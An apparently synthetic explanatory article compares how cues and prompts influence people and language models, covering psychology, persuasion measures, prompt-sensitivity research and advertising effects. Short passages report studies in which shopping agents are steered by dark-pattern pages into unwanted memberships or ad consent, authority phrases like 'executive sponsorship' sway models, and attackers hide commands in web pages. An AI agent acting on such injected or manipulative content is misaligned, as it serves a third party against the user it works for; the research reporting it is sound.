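# How prompts shape the behaviour of people and of language models

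## What counts as a prompt for a person and for a language model

A prompt is something one party supplies to get a response from another, such as a dentist's reminder card or the whisper that gives an actor the next line. Since large language models came into wide use, the word has also meant the text a model receives before it answers. A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a great deal of writing and uses them to produce new text. Prompts are a kind of cue, which is anything in the surroundings of a person or a model that changes what they are likely to do next. A dark sky is a cue to take an umbrella, but not a prompt, because nobody supplied it.

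The same web page can prompt both a person and a language model. Suppose a shopper reaches a page where a membership at $99.99 a year is already selected and the alternative is "No, thanks". Another customer uses a shopping agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, and the agent reaches the same page. Neither customer wants a membership, but both will pay for one unless the shopper or the agent changes the selection. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 people and five agents on pages like this one. The people avoided the preselected option 44% of the time and the agents between 13% and 37% of the time, but with so few participants the gap is too uncertain to show that people do better. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested agents and 200 people on several kinds of manipulative page. The designs worked on people about a third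 of the time and on agents more than 70% of the time.

The shopper sees the page's layout and remembers other checkouts. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* that an agent works from the page's underlying code or from a screenshot, and that an agent using the code tends to go through the elements in their structural order, whatever their size or colour. This difference in input can help or hurt the agent. Some of the agents that Guo and colleagues tested received labelled page elements along with the screenshot. The labels marked a faint close button that people could easily miss, but in another case they left out the small word "Advertisement" above a fake button. Because a person and an agent may respond to different cues on the same page, a fair comparison has to check what information each received.

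### Cues and prompts in psychology

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who explained conduct by its circumstances and consequences rather than by inner states, used the term *discriminative stimulus* for a stimulus that makes a response more likely without forcing it. In his standard example, a pigeon gets food for stretching its neck only while a light is on. Eventually the pigeon stretches mainly when the light is on, and the experimenter can change the likelihood of stretching at once by switching the light on or off. The light has this effect only because food followed stretching in the past. Skinner wrote in *Contingencies of Reinforcement* that such a stimulus "does not act as a goad". Similarly, a call to dinner usually brings a hungry guest to the table, but a guest who has eaten, or who resents the long wait, may not come.

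Health psychologists arrived at a similar idea while trying to explain why people who feel well do or do not go for check-ups. *Why People Use Health Services* (Rosenstock, 1966) describes readiness to act as depending on how likely people think they are to get a disease and how serious they think it would be for them. Their beliefs about the benefits and drawbacks of a particular step then influence which action they prefer. Rosenstock thought that even when all these beliefs were strong, a person might not act until some event, the *cue to action*, set the process off. The cue may be internal, such as a symptom, or external, such as a postcard from the dentist. The readier the person is, the weaker the cue can be. Someone who barely accepts that they could have tuberculosis may wait until they spit blood, while someone who accepts the risk may go for an x-ray after seeing a mobile x-ray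 unit in the street.

Rosenstock had better evidence for the beliefs than for the cue. He cited a survey of more than 1,000 adults in three cities. Of those who thought themselves susceptible to tuberculosis and saw a benefit in early detection, 82% had gone for a voluntary chest x-ray, against 21% of those who held neither belief. The interviewers asked about beliefs and past x-rays in the same sitting, so the x-ray may have shaped the beliefs. Rosenstock had no comparable figures for cues. He explained that they were hard to get because people forget a poster they glanced at months ago, and those who acted are more likely to remember what came before. Later work has only partly filled the gap. *Behavioral Modeling in Weight Management*, a 2026 review, covers 19 studies that applied Rosenstock's type of model. Ten measured cues to action and seven of those found a statistically significant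 effect, but the studies counted very different things as cues, from bodily symptoms to a vegetarian meal plan.

B. J. Fogg, who founded the Behavior Design Lab at Stanford University, turned a related idea into a tool for product designers. According to *A behavior model for persuasive design* (2009), a person does something only if they are sufficiently motivated, able to do it and triggered to do it, all at the same moment. Fogg replaced "trigger" with "prompt" in late 2017, as he notes on his web page *Prompts tell people to "do it now!"*. He uses the word broadly, so that a walk through the kitchen can prompt someone to open the fridge, although under the narrower definition the walk is a cue, not a prompt.

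Fogg's example of a well-made prompt is an email that Facebook sent to an account he had stopped using. It asked for one easy click on a large green "sign in" button. The click led to a page for finding acquaintances, which made a lasting return more likely. He classes the email as mainly a *facilitator*, a prompt that makes the act easier. A *spark* adds motivation, and a *signal* just reminds someone who is already willing and able.

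In *How Behavior Works*, Fogg currently summarises the model by saying that behaviour happens when motivation, ability and a prompt come together, and that when it does not happen, at least one of them is missing. This is hard to test because, unless a researcher measures motivation and ability beforehand, any failure to act can count afterwards as proof that one of them was too low. The model seems more useful as a checklist for designers than for making predictions. But Fogg, like Skinner and Rosenstock, holds that the effect of a prompt depends heavily on the state of whoever receives it, which is the point that matters most for a comparison with machines.

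### How text acts on a language model

A language model gets most of that prior state from training. Software first splits the incoming text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are then converted to probabilities. A token with score *z* has a probability of e^*z* divided by the sum of e^*z* over all tokens. The software picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the calculation again. Nearly all the probability goes to "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it spreads over many names after "My favourite city is". Because of the random draw, the same prompt can produce different answers, so experimenters run it many times and report a *compliance rate*, the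 share of runs (or of people) that follow the cue.

Training sets these probabilities. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. At this stage the model is good at continuing a text but not especially good at answering questions, and it may follow a question with more questions. Developers then ask people to compare answers, and train the model further so that the preferred kinds of answer become more probable. Many recent models are also trained on tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe most current systems as still "essentially token-prediction machines", but note that they increasingly generalise beyond their training data.

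A language model resembles the pigeon in that earlier training determines how much difference a cue makes, and the cue then shifts the probability of a response. (Skinner and the linguist Noam Chomsky famously disputed whether Skinner's account fits human speech at all.) But a person goes on learning during an experiment, and brings hunger, mood and private plans to it. In ordinary use, a model's internal numbers stay fixed while it answers, so anything specific to the occasion has to come from the input. Products that keep information about a customer typically insert stored notes into the prompt.

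Several parties usually contribute to that input. The developer or a business writes a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions and comes before the user's text. The user adds a request. Software may then add web pages, documents or the results of earlier actions. The model receives all of this as one sequence, with special markers showing where each part begins. It learns in training to give the system prompt more weight than a sentence on a web page, but it processes both in the same way and may treat the sentence as an instruction. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in web pages, a technique called *prompt injection*. A deceptive page can also mislead an agent without any hidden command. Tang and colleagues show an agent that was asked to subscribe to a content creator. The agent misread a trick question, concluded that the task required consent to personalised advertising,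 and ticked the box.

A prompt can also include framing, meaning words such as "This is urgent" that leave the task itself unchanged. On the dentist's postcard, "make an appointment" is the task and "you are overdue" is framing. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) drew this distinction in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, where they gave five models pairs of harmless but incompatible instructions, for example to argue only that remote work raises productivity and to argue only that it lowers it. Without framing, the models typically tried to acknowledge both sides. When a short phrase such as "This request has executive sponsorship" came before the second instruction, the models shifted towards that instruction, and claims of authority moved them most. Random text of the same length did not account for the shift. The phrase had little effect when it came before the first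 instruction, and models then attempted both tasks in more than 60% of cases, so the results describe one particular arrangement of the text.

### Measuring the effect of a cue

Some people who act after a message would have acted without it. The *persuasion rate* corrects for this. It is the share, among those who would not have acted anyway, whom the message moved to act. In an experiment where everyone in the treated group receives the message and nobody in the control group does, the formula is:

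persuasion rate = (treated share − control share) / (1 − control share)

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, calculate the persuasion rate for a 1924 experiment in Chicago. Of the voters who received a card reminding them to register, 42% registered, compared with 33% of those who received no card. The difference is 9 percentage points, but only 67% of voters were left to persuade, because 33% would have registered without a card. The persuasion rate is therefore 0.09 / 0.67, or 13.4%.

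If the message reaches only part of the treated group, researchers must also divide the result by the difference in exposure between the groups. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a hypothetical mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the treated group received it, and 80% of people would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. Advertisers seldom know exposure this exactly. The problem mostly disappears with a language model, because the experimenter puts the cue directly into the input.

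DellaVigna and Gentzkow do not expect the measure to stay constant across settings, since it depends on the quality of the message and on what people believed beforehand. Jun and Lee (2023), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the causal version as the probability that a person acts with the message, given that they would not act without it. They show that the usual calculation often overstates this probability. Random assignment with full exposure avoids that error but leaves a smaller one in the other direction. If the card put some Chicagoans off registering, they offset some of those it persuaded, and the formula gives too low a figure.

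The second measure is *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability of an answer divided by the probability of its alternative. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 88% about 2.0 and 99% about 4.6. Percentages compress differences near 0% and 100%, where models' probabilities often fall, so the rise from 88% to 99% is larger in log-odds than the rise from 50% to 88%.

| Control share | Treated share | Persuasion rate | Change in log-odds |
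|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 11% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 61% | 22% | 0.4 |
| 88% | 99% | 92% | 2.6 |

The two measures disagree most in the first row. A cue that raises the rate of an act from 1% to 12% has a low persuasion rate, because most of its audience still doesn't act, but it multiplies the odds of the act by more than 13. The persuasion rate is the better guide to how many decisions changed, while log-odds better measure the strength of the cue. Log-odds particularly suit language models because, when an answer is a choice between two tokens, they exactly equal the difference between the two tokens' scores. They also quantify Rosenstock's point about readiness. An increase of one unit in log-odds raises one actor's probability of acting from 50% to 73%, but another's from 1% to only about 2.7%.

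Log-odds have no finite value at exactly 0% or 100%, and a small experiment cannot distinguish 99% from 100%. Guo and colleagues had to use a special statistical method for one visual trick because the people and four of the five agents avoided it every time.

### Influence and control

A high score on either measure does not settle whether someone who reliably changes an act with a cue has controlled the actor or only influenced it. A red light stops nearly every driver, and a system prompt that asks for answers in French gets French nearly every time. Many people would say that the developer controlled the model's output. They would be less inclined to say that the city controlled the drivers, any of whom might go through the light to get an injured passenger to hospital.

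Skinner saw no sharp line here. He held that a discriminative stimulus is only one of the conditions that control a response, and that someone who could arrange all of them could guarantee the response. Chai and Railton look at what the actor can do without outside control, including forming expectations, choosing and planning. They note that people revise their final goals as well as their plans, whereas humans still set most of an AI agent's goals and leave it to work out the intermediate steps. By that standard, the two purchases differ even if both include the membership, because the shopper failed to protect their own purpose, while the agent was pursuing one that its customer had supplied as text. The store's page reached the agent as more text in the same sequence.

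## How the wording of a prompt changes answers

Most people asked "How would you raet this text?" answer as if "rate" were spelt correctly. But the misspelling gives a language model different tokens, so every score it then computes can shift slightly. *Prompt sensitivity* is how much a model's answer changes when the wording or format of a prompt changes but its meaning stays the same. Such a change gives neither a person nor a model a reason to answer differently.

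### How much answers vary in recent models

Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that changing only the spacing, capitals and separators in a prompt could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, as Sadrieh recounts in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues measured the effect in newer models by altering the questions in six standard tests of knowledge, logic and mathematics while trying to preserve their meaning. They added typos, deleted small common words, split words in two, padded the text with quotation marks or line breaks, and paraphrased whole questions.

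They give the largest fall in accuracy as 12% in their abstract and about 21% in their conclusion. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in commercial models and in open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from late 2025, lost an average of 2.79 percentage points under three of the most harmful changes to individual words. It still lost 2.38 points when it reasoned step by step before answering. The changes also made the written reasoning worse, which may be why reasoning helped so little.

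An average fall in accuracy can hide the fact that some answers changed from wrong to right. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variation in a model's results into a part due to the difficulty of the questions and a part due to their wording. For example, a model might face two questions, each in ten versions. If it gets one right in all ten versions and the other wrong in all ten, difficulty accounts for all the variation. If it gets each question right in five versions, wording accounts for all of it. If it gets one question right in nine versions and the other in three, the total variance is 0.24. The difference between the questions contributes 0.09 and the differences between versions contribute 0.15, so wording accounts for about 63%.

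In most of the open-weight models, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance. In the commercial models, which varied less overall, it accounted for more than a quarter. The share was above half on MMLU and GPQA, two widely used tests of academic knowledge, and lower on the other four tests. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to many models having reached similar competence on those two tests. Once most models can answer most questions, differences in difficulty shrink and the share due to wording rises, even if the answers are no less stable than before.

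Small shifts matter most when people use a test to choose between models with similar scores. A single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Many of these reorderings were slight. A rank correlation of 1 means an identical order, and swapping two neighbours among six models lowers it to 0.94. The average correlation was 0.87 to 0.91 for split words and extra spaces around punctuation, but 0.63 to 0.67 for quotation marks and line breaks. Combined changes could do far more damage, with some pairs lowering the accuracy of one small model, Qwen3-8B, on MMLU by up to about 45%.

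Sadrieh tested four models and found that a given phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the particular combination of phrasing and example. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, found that prompts with higher average scores were also more stable when their style changed. The stable prompts tended to use specialist terms and to state explicitly what the model should do. The link between score and stability may be partly arithmetic, because a prompt that gets nearly every answer right has little room to vary.

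Some behaviour hardly changes when a prompt is reworded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on questions about what to deal with first in a given situation. It used 262 paraphrases that had passed checks for equal meaning, and found no statistically reliable shift in the models' overall priorities. Individual answers may still have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

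### How small changes add up

Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, found a simple regularity in how such changes combine. They built prompts from interchangeable fragments and ended each with an unrelated question with two permitted answers. The fragments were animals in a list, entries in a block of technical data, paraphrases of sentences in a short story, or typos in the story. The questions were whether the model preferred 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, and whether the model was conscious.

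For 16 models, Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured the log-odds of one answer over 12,000 random combinations of fragments in each setting. They then fitted a sum:

log-odds of "yes" ≈ starting value + effect of fragment 1 + effect of fragment 2 + … + effect of the last fragment

Boix-Adsera and Tessler fitted a formula in which each fragment has a fixed effect in its position, whatever the other fragments are. The fit was good for such a simple formula. Among prompts kept out of the fitting, it explained about 75% of the variation in log-odds in the median case, and between 54% and 93% in nine-tenths of cases. Some of the rest comes from interactions, where the effect of one fragment depends on another.

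Boix-Adsera and Tessler's main example uses Qwen3-8B. The model read six sentences about a woman walking along a winding path, and then the question about causing one harm to prevent five. It answered "no" with a probability of 94%. When they paraphrased all six sentences, for instance changing "small grassy clearing" to "compact grassy glade", it answered "yes" with a probability of 99.93%, although the story still had nothing to do with the question.

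In log-odds, the original probability of "yes" is ln(0.06 / 0.94), or about −2.75. The new one is ln(0.9993 / 0.0007), or about 7.26. The shift is therefore about 10, which is an average of 1.7 for each of the six sentences. The sentences did not really contribute equally, but equal steps show how the probability would move:

| Sentences paraphrased | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
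| 0 | −2.75 | 6% |
| 1 | −1.08 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 3 | 2.26 | 91% |
| 4 | 3.93 | 98.1% |
| 5 | 5.59 | 99.6% |
| 6 | 7.26 | 99.93% |

The second paraphrase adds 39 percentage points and the sixth adds only 0.3. The same push from the wording has little effect when a model is already nearly certain of its answer. This helps explain why rewording can lower Claude Opus 4.5's scores on standard tests by only a few points but reverse another model's answer to a contested moral question.

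The six paraphrases are also far from typical, because Boix-Adsera and Tessler selected them to shift the answer in the same direction. In an ordinary rewording, some fragments make "yes" more likely and others make "no" more likely. Suppose each of 20 sentences randomly raises or lowers the log-odds by the same amount *b*. The standard deviation of the total is then √20 × *b*, or about 4.5*b*. If all 20 shift the log-odds in the same direction, the total changes by 20*b*, so the two extremes are 40*b* apart, about nine times the standard deviation. Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured a ratio of about ten on average. Rewording a prompt without such selection should therefore produce a much smaller shift than in the example.

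Reasoning before answering did not remove the effect. The commercial model GPT-5.6-terra answered "yes" to the question about harm 31% of the time with one arrangement of typos in the story and 87% of the time with another. Boix-Adsera and Tessler chose the commercial models' questions from those on which the answers already varied, so these results do not show how common such large swings are. Every question had two permitted answers, so the experiments provide little information about a model's *reachable set*, all the outputs that some permitted input can produce.

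Nobody has yet explained why the effects add up so neatly. Some of the cues may be more relevant than they look. One model leaned towards accepting the harm after a list that included wasps, rats and vipers, and against it after one with penguins and red pandas. Animal lists often had similar effects on different models. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that different models may share weak associations between cues and particular answers. Reading about vipers might also change how people think about harm, but the experiment did not test people.

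### Whether people are as sensitive

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave the same reworded instructions to people and to five open-weight models. The models rated texts for offensiveness and politeness, looked for irony, and classified emotions. They labelled each text 100 times under each version of the instructions. People did only the offensiveness and emotion tasks, each with one basic and nine altered versions of the instructions. Ten people labelled each text under each version. No one saw more than one version per task, so nobody could compare the wordings.

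Li and colleagues expected some of the changes to make little difference to people, such as adding "please", substituting synonyms, introducing typos, using capitals, altering punctuation and reordering the labels. They expected people to react more to a new set of labels, added definitions, a request for a confidence score or a justification, or an appeal to answer carefully or quickly. They measured how far the distribution of answers under each version was from the distribution under the basic one, with 0 meaning the two were identical and higher values meaning they differed more.

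The models mostly followed these expectations. On offensiveness, each model's average distance was between 0.06 and 0.12 for the supposedly harmless changes and between 0.19 and 0.32 for the others. Reordering the labels was an exception, since it shifted the models' answers much more than most harmless changes did. The largest model with a standard design, Llama-3.3-70B, was the steadiest overall.

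Among people the average distance was 0.32, against 0.22 for the models on the same versions. At first sight people look more sensitive, but most of their distance probably comes from the small number of answers. Ten people will rarely give exactly the same spread of labels as another ten, even with identical instructions. The distances varied much less between versions for people than for models, with a standard deviation of 0.03 against 0.14, so the particular change made less difference to people. Li and colleagues also ran significance tests on the human answers, which give a clearer picture:

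| Change to the instructions | Task | Distance in the five models | Detectable shift in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and" instead of "or" in the list of labels | Offensiveness | 0.03–0.10 | No |
| Misspelt labels | Offensiveness | 0.09–0.51 | No |
| Misspelt labels | Emotion | 0.14–0.35 | Yes |
| Reversed order of labels | Offensiveness | 0.18–0.48 | Yes |
| Seven-point scale instead of five labels | Offensiveness | 0.35–0.57 | Yes |
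| Request to answer carefully | Emotion | 0.04–0.09 | Yes |

Both people and models clearly changed their answers when the set of labels changed. This is reasonable, because a seven-point scale offers different choices from five labels, and "extreme" does not mean quite the same as "very offensive". Li and colleagues conclude that typos and reversed label order affect people less than models. The comparison of distances supports this, although reversing the labels did shift people's offensiveness ratings, and one set of misspelt labels shifted their emotion answers. Asking for care detectably changed people's answers but barely changed the models' answers, perhaps because people can decide to put in more effort.

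The human results are less certain than they appear in the table. Li and colleagues made 18 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one apparent shift at the usual threshold. The shifts for reversed labels and for the request for care barely passed that threshold. The tests also treat all answers as independent, although each person labelled 20 texts, so a few unusual people in one group could look like an effect of wording. Some people may also have stopped reading the instructions after the first few texts, which would hide a real effect. The models tested were fairly small or old, and none were commercial.

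#### When the instructions are irrelevant or misleading

A more drastic change is to replace the instruction with one that does not fit the task. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) did this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, where the task was to decide whether one sentence shows that another is true. Earlier research had found that models did this task about as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with proper ones. Some researchers took this as a sign that models do not use instructions as people do, but they had assumed, without testing it, that people would do badly with the wrong instructions.

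Webson and colleagues collected 597 responses online, excluded 93 participants who had answered too fast, and compared the rest with four models on the same 194 items. Each person's first item was the test, so nobody could learn the task from earlier examples. Some people saw an irrelevant remark between the two sentences, such as a complaint that inflections (grammatical word endings) are annoying. They still got 79% right, while the four models got between 67% and 83%. Without instructions, people evidently defaulted to judging whether one sentence followed from the other. A model's success with an irrelevant prompt is therefore poor evidence that it ignores instructions.

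People and most of the models responded differently to misleading instructions. One item pairs a passage explaining that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit a doe with the sentence "A Female rabbit is called a buck". The instruction is to judge whether the passage and the sentence share many words. The correct answer is yes, but the sentence is false. Webson and colleagues chose all the misleading items so that following the instruction and judging whether the sentence was true would give opposite answers. People usually followed the instruction. T0++ and Flan-T5, two models that developers had trained heavily on language tasks, often judged whether the sentence was true instead, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved most like people, though its results varied widely between instructions.

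In this experiment, the models were not sensitive enough to wording, because the changes altered what the prompt meant. A model that follows instructions well responds to changes in meaning and ignores changes in form. A single score for how much the answers change cannot distinguish between responses to these two kinds of change. All four models are now several generations old, so the results are more useful for designing comparisons than for judging how current models behave.

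#### Wording in surveys

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend on how questions are asked. Li and colleagues cite work on the effects of wording, synonyms and answer formats. They also mention the biases of *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree with statements, and *recency*, a tendency to choose the last options offered. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) likewise compares the effects of prompt layout on models with the effects of question order on survey respondents.

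Wording effects in people and models probably have different causes, even where the results look alike. A person who hears a long list of options over the telephone may remember the last ones best, whereas a model has the whole list in its input when it answers. The effects may also differ in size. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier study by Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) found that commercial models reacted to changes in survey questions that made very little difference to people. Survey research therefore shows that people are sensitive to wording too, but not that they are equally sensitive to the same changes.

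### The comparison with hypnosis

Boix-Adsera and Tessler chose the name "model hypnosis" because many weak cues together can change an answer almost completely. They see some resemblance to Ericksonian hypnosis, a clinical approach in which a therapist combines subtle suggestions and ambiguities so that their effects accumulate. Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025) go further in *Automatic minds*, arguing that hypnotised people and language models both respond automatically, monitor themselves poorly and depend heavily on the immediate context.

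Hypnotic suggestion has measurable effects in at least some people. Riva and colleagues describe studies in which hypnotised people carry out a suggested movement but feel that it happens by itself. Brain scans show reduced activity in an area important for voluntary action, while the area that drives the muscles remains strongly active. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and hypnotised people find it harder to ignore the word. Suggestions can also make people temporarily forget things, or confidently remember events that never happened. According to one explanation, *cold control theory*, the hypnotised person forms and carries out an intention in the normal way but is not aware of having it.

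A model that accepts a false premise in a prompt and elaborates on it somewhat resembles a person responding to hypnosis. But a hypnotist's suggestion usually works through its meaning, because the words describe the effect. Someone who hears that their arm is growing heavy feels a heavy arm. The weak cues in the reworded story about a walk don't describe their effect, since the story never mentions causing harm or answering "yes". An explicit instruction in a prompt is closer to a hypnotic suggestion than those cues are, but nobody needs the idea of hypnosis to explain why a model follows an instruction.

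Hypnosis also takes people out of their usual state. Researchers can compare the same person with and without it, and they find that some people respond strongly and others hardly at all. A model uses the same internal numbers and the same procedure whether it reads the original story or the paraphrased one. It has no usual state of sound judgment for the paraphrases to disrupt.

Poor self-monitoring is the most promising part of the analogy, but it is hard to define. Riva and colleagues first describe models as lacking any supervisory system, and later accept that they have some self-monitoring, though it is unreliable. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 slightly, which fits the second description. People do not lose self-monitoring entirely either. Adults who respond to a suggestion that they are children may write in a childish hand but still perform like adults on tests of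 abilities outside the suggestion.

Riva and colleagues claim only a functional parallel between hypnotised people and language models. A hypnotised person has a body, emotions and a lifetime of memories, while they hold that a model has no inner experience. A closer human counterpart to the weak cues may be the nudge, a change in how options are presented. Boix-Adsera and Tessler also mention nudges, which researchers have tested extensively on people. Researchers do not yet know whether dozens of irrelevant details add up in a person as they do in a model. They can give a model thousands of versions of a prompt without it remembering the earlier ones, but cannot do that with a person.

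### Sensitivity as a fault or a sign of ambiguity

A change of answer need not be a mistake if the question has no clear answer. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this idea on the labelling of political texts, for example as being about taxes or gun control. They had 13 models repeat labelling tasks from 14 published studies, using 100 texts per study. The three researchers labelled the same texts by the same written rules, without conferring, and 165 online workers labelled a selection of them.

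In the agreement scores below, 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In the seven studies with clearer categories, the three human coders agreed with one another at 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, agreement among the coders fell to 0.28, and agreement between those same models and the coders fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. These models therefore did about as well as another human coder would have, and had trouble with the same categories.

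The models also tended to disagree on the same texts that divided the human coders. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among the models as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that give a text the label. It is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the clearer studies it averaged 0.075 for texts on which the human coders were unanimous and 0.25 for texts on which they disagreed. With 13 models, one dissenter gives 0.14 and two give 0.26. Most models were also more sensitive to small changes in the prompt on the texts that divided people, so prompt sensitivity gives some indication of which texts are hard.

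Clearer instructions helped both people and models. For one study of whether texts discuss an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the labelling rules with sharper definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. This rise may overstate how much the new rules helped, because the coders had written the rules themselves and had already labelled the texts once. Most of the recent models, which had no such advantage, also agreed better with people under the new rules. Two small models did worse, perhaps because the longer rules were too complicated for them.

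Camuffo and colleagues are more worried about similar labelling work in business research. In their demonstrations, apparently minor choices such as the phrasing of the prompt or the choice of model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They too blame vague categories for some of this. If a researcher asks how "scientific" a business plan is without defining the word, a model may give high scores to fluent or promotional writing instead. They add that even rare errors can bias a study's conclusions if the errors are systematic. For example, if a model rates fluent plans too highly and better-funded companies write more fluently, the study will overstate the link between funding and scientific thinking, even if its labels are accurate on average.

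The two positions are compatible. Ambiguity puts the probability of an answer near 50%, where a small push from the wording has its greatest effect, as the table of six sentences shows. This explains why answers change most on hard cases, but it does not justify the wording's influence. A model that tracked ambiguity well would give each answer about half the time under every wording, or would say that the case was unclear. Qwen3-8B instead gave nearly opposite answers with great confidence, depending on how someone had described a walk. Brittlebench mostly uses questions with agreed answers, so ambiguity can explain little of the loss there, except where a deleted word has made a question unclear.

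Some of the sensitivity appears to result from training and to be removable. Sadrieh trained models on several phrasings of each instruction at once and found that, for 57% of the internal numbers being trained, at least two phrasings required changes in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these changes, which cancels about a fifth of their total size. Sadrieh's two methods resolve the conflicts before each update. When he applied them to all of a model's internal numbers, they nearly halved the variation on individual examples with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that much of that variation had not been helping the models answer correctly.

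## How far advertising and propaganda move people

Unlike typos, advertisements and propaganda usually give people a reason to change their answer, or something that resembles one, and their makers choose the words and pictures carefully. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) cites a figure of $256 billion for advertising spending in the United States in 2019. Yet in the best experiments a typical advertisement has very little effect on its audience, and a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot can have several times as much.

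### How a message can change what people do

The simplest way to change someone's choice is to tell them something they did not know, such as that a nearby shop sells the same coffee for less. A reminder, such as a postcard from the dentist, brings a decision to mind at a useful moment without telling them anything new. Other messages depend on repetition. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*, and a familiar brand name can feel like the safe choice in a shop.

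Advertisements can persuade by association, through what appears beside the product. In one experiment in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's review, a South African lender mailed loan offers to its customers. Adding a photograph of a woman to the letter raised the application rate from 8.5% to 9.1%, a persuasion rate of 0.7%.

A message can also show people what others think or how powerful its sender is. Someone who sees a party's posters on every wall may decide to go along with the party while doubting every word on them. A government that controls every radio station can also keep rival messages off the air.

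New information should have the most effect on people who know little about the subject, and less on buyers of a famous brand. Some propaganda depends on scale, such as posters on every wall or a monopoly of the airwaves. An experiment that shows one advertisement to one person at home cannot measure the effect of either, so the small effects below are limited evidence about propaganda on that scale.

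### Television advertising for familiar brands

Companies advertise most when and where they expect to sell most, so a simple comparison of advertising and sales exaggerates the effect of advertising. To avoid this problem, Shapiro and colleagues studied 288 large American brands of packaged goods using variation in advertising that came from how companies buy airtime. Companies buy as much as 80% of their airtime well in advance, often in bulk, and their later purchases depend on which slots remain in which city. After adjusting for lasting differences between stores, for seasons and for national trends, the researchers treated the remaining variation as roughly random. They got nearly the same results by comparing counties on opposite sides of the border between two television markets, where similar shoppers see different amounts of advertising.

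The researchers measure the *advertising elasticity*, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% increase in advertising. Old advertisements count too, but less each week. In the main version of the model, an advertisement loses 10% of its remaining weight each week, so its weight halves in six to seven weeks. The researchers assumed that rate, but the typical elasticity was similar when they estimated the rate from the data.

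The median elasticity was 0.014 and the mean 0.023, so doubling a brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1% at the median and 1.6% at the mean. For two-thirds of the brands, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reviews of earlier published studies had given averages above 0.15. Those averages may be higher partly because researchers published mainly the large effects, and partly because brands tend to advertise when sales are already good. The closest earlier evidence, a set of experiments from the 1980s that randomly varied the advertisements households received, gave an average of 0.05 for established products.

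Most of this advertising lost money at the margin. If the manufacturer's margin is 30% of the retail price, the median brand earned back about 12 cents for each dollar it spent in a given week. Only about a third of the brands did better with their whole advertising schedule than with none, although many of the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the brand gained or lost money. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may overrate advertising because they rely on poor analyses or because their careers depend on it.

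Most shoppers already knew these brands, so another week of advertisements gave them almost no new information. The estimates do not measure how much advertising helped make the brands familiar in the first place.

### Political advertisements

Political scientists often explain small average effects by supposing that advertisements work well on some people, in some circumstances, and badly on others. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested this during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In 59 experiments over 29 weeks, they randomly assigned 34,000 Americans to see either current campaign advertisements, 49 in all, or a car insurance advertisement, then asked everyone about the candidates.

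An advertisement moved opinion of the candidate it praised or attacked by an average of 0.049 points in the intended direction on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved voting intentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The differences in effect between advertisements were hardly larger than chance would produce. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts.

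With 1,000 or 2,000 people a week, a few experiments in this series gave large results by luck. The largest positive one was 0.432 points, according to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, a later list of minor corrections. If journals had published only the few significant results, readers might have been misled into building theories about why those advertisements worked or backfired.

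*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a campaign than a single viewing. For six weeks before the 2020 US election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers with other advertisements. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week, and the most exposed 1% saw at least 175.

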